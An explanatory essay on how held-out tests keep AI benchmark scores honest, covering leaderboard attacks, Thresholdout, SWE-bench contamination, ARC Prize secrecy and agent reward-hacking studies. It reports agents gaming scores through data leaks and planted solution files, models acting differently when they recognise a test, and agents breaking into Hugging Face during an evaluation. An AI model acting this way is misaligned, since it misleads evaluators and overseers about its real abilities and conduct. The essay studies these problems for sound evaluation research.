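Yang and colleagues saw the decline in their models only because they also graded them on separate questions, with a judge that had no part in the training. AI developers call this a held-out test, an evaluation whose items neither the system nor its trainers had during training. It is much like an unannounced exam, where everyone may know the subject and style of the questions but nobody has seen the questions themselves.

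The developer is more like Lazear's student than the model is. The student studies because any topic might come up, but a model in training doesn't respond to the risk of a test it has never met. If a developer trains a model on 1,000 arithmetic problems and then tests it on the same 1,000, it may do well because it has memorised the answers. Testing it on 1,000 new problems shows whether it can do arithmetic. Secrecy therefore makes the score more accurate without making the model try harder. It can still change how the developer trains the model, because a company that wants a good score on unknown problems has to cover the whole subject, or at least everything that resembles the expected test.

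Keeping the test questions out of training stops the training process from fitting them, but the developer can still test many versions of the model and publish the score of the best one. Suppose a developer has 50 versions, and each would get 70% of all possible questions right. On a test of 100 questions, luck typically moves a score by about 4.6 points either way, and the best of the 50 versions scores about 80%. That version would score about 70% on a new test. With 1,000 questions, the best version scores about 73%. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so the real inflation is usually smaller. But the published score is still too high, even if the developer is honest and no version has seen the questions.

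### Learning the answers from the scores

A developer who sees enough scores can do much better than pick the luckiest version. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how to climb a competition's leaderboard without any skill at prediction. They had in mind Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction competitions. Kaggle published the test items but kept the correct answers secret, so an entry was a list of answers. It scored one part of each list immediately for a public leaderboard and kept the other part for the final ranking.

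Suppose a competition has 12,000 yes-or-no items, and 4,000 of them count for the public leaderboard. A contestant submits 500 lists of random guesses. Each gets about half of the 4,000 right, but some do slightly better by luck. He keeps the 250 or so lists that scored at least 50%, which average 50.6%, and combines them into a new list by majority vote on each item. On the public items, each vote has only a 50.6% chance of being right, but the majority is right about 58% of the time.

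The new list scores about 58% on the public leaderboard, ten standard deviations above what a single random list would get. With 2,000 random lists the contestant would reach about 65%, and with 10,000 about 81%. He can do this without knowing which items count toward the public score. His list still scores 50% on the 8,000 items that Kaggle holds back for the final ranking, because none of the scores he saw depended on those items.

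Blum and Hardt prove that this bias grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of items behind the public score. Kaggle tried to limit the damage by restricting how often people could submit and by rounding scores, typically to 0.00001. With 4,000 items, one more right answer changes the score by 0.00025, so this rounding concealed nothing. At that size, the proof holds even when scores are rounded in steps of up to about 1.6 percentage points.

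The remedy Blum and Hardt proposed, the Ladder, gives a contestant a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Even without a margin, 500 lists of random guesses would set a new best only about seven times on average, so the contestant learns almost nothing from the rest. When Blum and Hardt ran a version of the attack adapted to the Ladder, the final score was off by no more than the luck expected in the best of the random lists, about 2.4 points for 500 lists.

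Honest contestants may do little harm to an ordinary leaderboard's accuracy. Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rerun a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, and public and final scores differed by no more than chance would explain. Blum and Hardt suggest that contestants who check the leaderboard only to see whether a new entry clearly beats their last one are, in effect, already using the Ladder.

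### Adding noise to the answers

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to use one held-out set many times. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data, which the developer can't see. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score plus a small random error and takes one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

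Suppose the threshold is four points. If a model scores 72% on the training data and 71% on the held-out data, the developer is told 72% and learns only that the model hasn't overfitted much. If the held-out score is 61%, he sees that score with a little noise added, perhaps 60.4% or 61.7%. The random guesser would score about 50% on both sets, so he would nearly always get back the training score he already knew. The threshold is also slightly random, so a developer can't locate the held-out score exactly by watching when the answers switch.

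The budget matters because random errors cancel out. If a developer could ask for the same score 100 times, with a new error each time, the average would be ten times as precise as one answer. Both methods have to withhold information. Two 2014 papers, one by Hardt and Ullman and one by Steinke and Ullman, show under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer much more than n² questions about n items if each question can depend on earlier answers.

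Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with no real signal. They gave each of 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples a random yes-or-no label and 10,000 random attributes. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that happened to correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a model. Without Thresholdout, the model scored over 63% on both sets, though no model could do better than 50% on new data. With Thresholdout, the analyst's estimate of the model's accuracy was within about four points of the truth. When 20 of the attributes did carry a real signal, the analyst still found a good model.

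The formal guarantee requires much more data than the experiment used. By its formula, a developer needs about 1.6 million held-out items to get 500 answers that are all within ten points of the truth, with 95% confidence, even if none of his models overfits. Dwork and colleagues say they didn't intend the formula's settings for direct use.

Unlike the coin toss over Anna's pay, Thresholdout's randomness works regardless of anyone's attitude to risk. It limits how much each answer reveals, which keeps the held-out items secret for longer. It works even if the developer knows the whole procedure, including the size of the random errors.

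### A leaked test and a guarded one

A test can also leak before anyone submits anything. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024, and AI companies have often used it to compare their models. In each problem, a model must fix a real bug in one of 12 open-source projects, and hidden automated tests check the fix. But the projects and the original fixes are public, so both can end up in models' training data.

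OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit from February. OpenAI used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Given only a problem's identifying number, Google's model reproduced details of the bug and the corrected code. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the 500 problems each model had seen.

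The audit also found faults in the tests. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and at least 59.4% had serious flaws. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct fix would fail unless the model guessed the name or had seen the original fix.

The two faults together make a high score hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points on the 500-problem test. The best published score had risen by only 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the previous six months. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, but leaked answers could account for the industry's apparent progress. OpenAI has stopped reporting the score. On its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the research institute Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed".

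The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, has tried to keep its tests secret from the start. Its ARC-AGI puzzles measure how well a system can work out unfamiliar rules. According to its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, anyone can practise on a public set of puzzles, while the foundation tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set and shows a private set only to a few trusted parties. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the foundation's contest, lists 120 tasks in each of the two secret sets for the second version of the puzzles.

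The semi-private set is called that because the foundation has to send the puzzles to the companies' own computers to test their models. It requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, and it leaves web search off so that no puzzle ends up on the internet. It also watches the gap between the public and semi-private scores. A narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private puzzles have leaked, but the gap also narrows when a model gets nearly everything right on both sets.

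The ARC Prize Foundation tells companies not to use its tests to tune their models, and it releases a new version of the puzzles roughly once a year. According to its *ARC Prize 2025* (2025), contestants in that year's contest saw running scores on the semi-private set, but the foundation scored the private set only once, after entries closed. Blum and Hardt's random guesser would learn nothing useful from that score, because he could no longer submit. The foundation's testing policy doesn't mention adding noise to scores. Writing new puzzles is expensive, but it also helps against leaks that no leaderboard rule can stop.

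### Agents that see one test and face another

An AI agent, a language model that can write and run code by itself, can now do the developer's job of trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such agents take shortcuts that raise their visible score but fail on unseen data. The researchers gave each agent training data and a public test set, and told it to improve a prediction program until its time ran out. The public set included the correct answers, but the instructions allowed the agent to use them only through the scoring program. The researchers then ran the finished program on a third set, which the basic instructions didn't mention.

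Each of three tasks contains a deliberate trap. One resembles predicting patients' blood pressure from their age and weight, with the same patients in both the training data and the public test. A program can look up a patient's earlier readings instead of learning how age matters, but this fails on the third, hidden set, which contains only new patients. In another task, the training data contain near-copies of the public test items, with the same answers. The last task is almost the same as Blum and Hardt's example. Its labels are coin flips, so a program that scores far above 50% must have fitted those particular labels.

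Seven agents each did 180 runs, with data sets of 100, 10,000 or 100,000 rows. In half of the runs, the instructions also warned against shortcuts such as leaks and duplicates. Two AI judges decided whether each finished program was a case of reward hacking. The table gives the percentage of runs they flagged, averaged over the two judges.

| Agent | All runs | Without the warning | With the warning |
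|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3 | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All seven | 57.1 | 60.2 | 54.0 |

The warning lowered the average rate by only 6.2 points, and most of the drop came from GPT-5.4. Kimi K2.5 looks the most honest partly because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. Its rate in the other 79 was 46.8%.

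Banning particular cheats may prevent more cheating than a general warning. In a small preliminary trial, Prasad and colleagues had an agent improve another language model under rules that forbade, for example, training on the test questions. The agent didn't cheat in any of four runs, but it cheated in four out of five after they removed four of the rules. The runs also differed in length and in the model being improved, so this evidence is only suggestive.

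"Hacking" may be too harsh a word for some of these runs. The judges were instructed to count a program as hacking if it did well in public and badly on the third set, even if it came from ordinary optimisation. Looking up a patient's earlier readings is sensible if the same patients will come back, and an agent without the warning had little reason to think they wouldn't. That may be why the rate was 82.5% on this task and only 16.3% on the coin flips. The warning mentioned this kind of overlap, though, so runs in which agents ignored it are harder to excuse.

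Six of the seven agents each named or questioned the shortcut in at least 88% of their runs that both judges called hacking. Agents often named it without expressing doubt. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a success in 78% of its hacking runs and questioned it in 1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 35%.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted ways to cheat and secretly recorded whether models used them, rather than using a hidden test. They had 12 models play text games such as Wordle with access to a set of files. One file might contain the solution, and another might reveal a bug in the game. Software recorded when a model opened the solution or exploited the bug, so nobody had to judge the model's intentions.

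Models cheated at least once in 17.2% of the three-game runs on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In separate experiments with smaller groups of models, most cheated more when the games were harder, and forbidding cheating outright reduced it but did not end it. A model that had cheated in one game nearly always cheated again in later ones. The alarm detects only the cheats that the researchers planted, and it counts a model as cheating even if it opens the solution file but never uses the answer.

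The two studies found very different hacking rates for some of the same models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hacked in 69% of runs in BAITBENCH and 9.5% in the games, and GPT-5.4 in 50% and 8.5%, while Kimi K2.5 hacked in about 20% in both. A developer who ran only one of these tests could badly misjudge how a model would behave in the other. Neither study covers newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### When a model recognises the test

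A held-out test predicts ordinary behaviour only if the model treats the test like any other job. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Suppose a model takes a dishonest shortcut in 20% of ordinary jobs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises three tests in four. The developer will see shortcuts in 5% of tests and underestimate the problem by a factor of four. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help if the model can recognise a test by its format. Unannounced inspections of American hospitals had a similar weakness, because staff knew that the inspectors were in the building.

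In the SWE-bench audit, for example, GPT-5.2's written reasoning on one problem included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior." This was harmless in itself, since a programmer might well expect tests. Prasad and colleagues also cite a March 2026 Anthropic post on evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, as a case of a model that located an encrypted set of answers. Individual cases can't show how often models recognise a test or how much their behaviour changes when they do. The BAITBENCH figures don't show this either, because they record whether an agent noticed the shortcut, not whether it suspected a second test.

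A developer could measure how much the signs of a test affect a model's behavior by giving it the same job twice, once with those signs and once disguised as ordinary work, and comparing the results. If the model behaved equally well both times, it might not take shortcuts, or it might have recognized the disguised job as a test.

Keeping a scoring rule secret can also lead models to try to discover it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Agents that knew the scoring rule would have had less reason to look for it, but they might have exploited it.

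Secrecy also makes a test's mistakes harder to find. SWE-bench Verified was public, and experts had screened each problem before OpenAI published it. Yet when at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems for the audit, they found about 82 that were flawed. If a private test had as many flawed problems, a good model would lose marks for correct answers and nobody outside could show why. A panel of academics reviews the ARC Prize Foundation's methods but doesn't check individual results.
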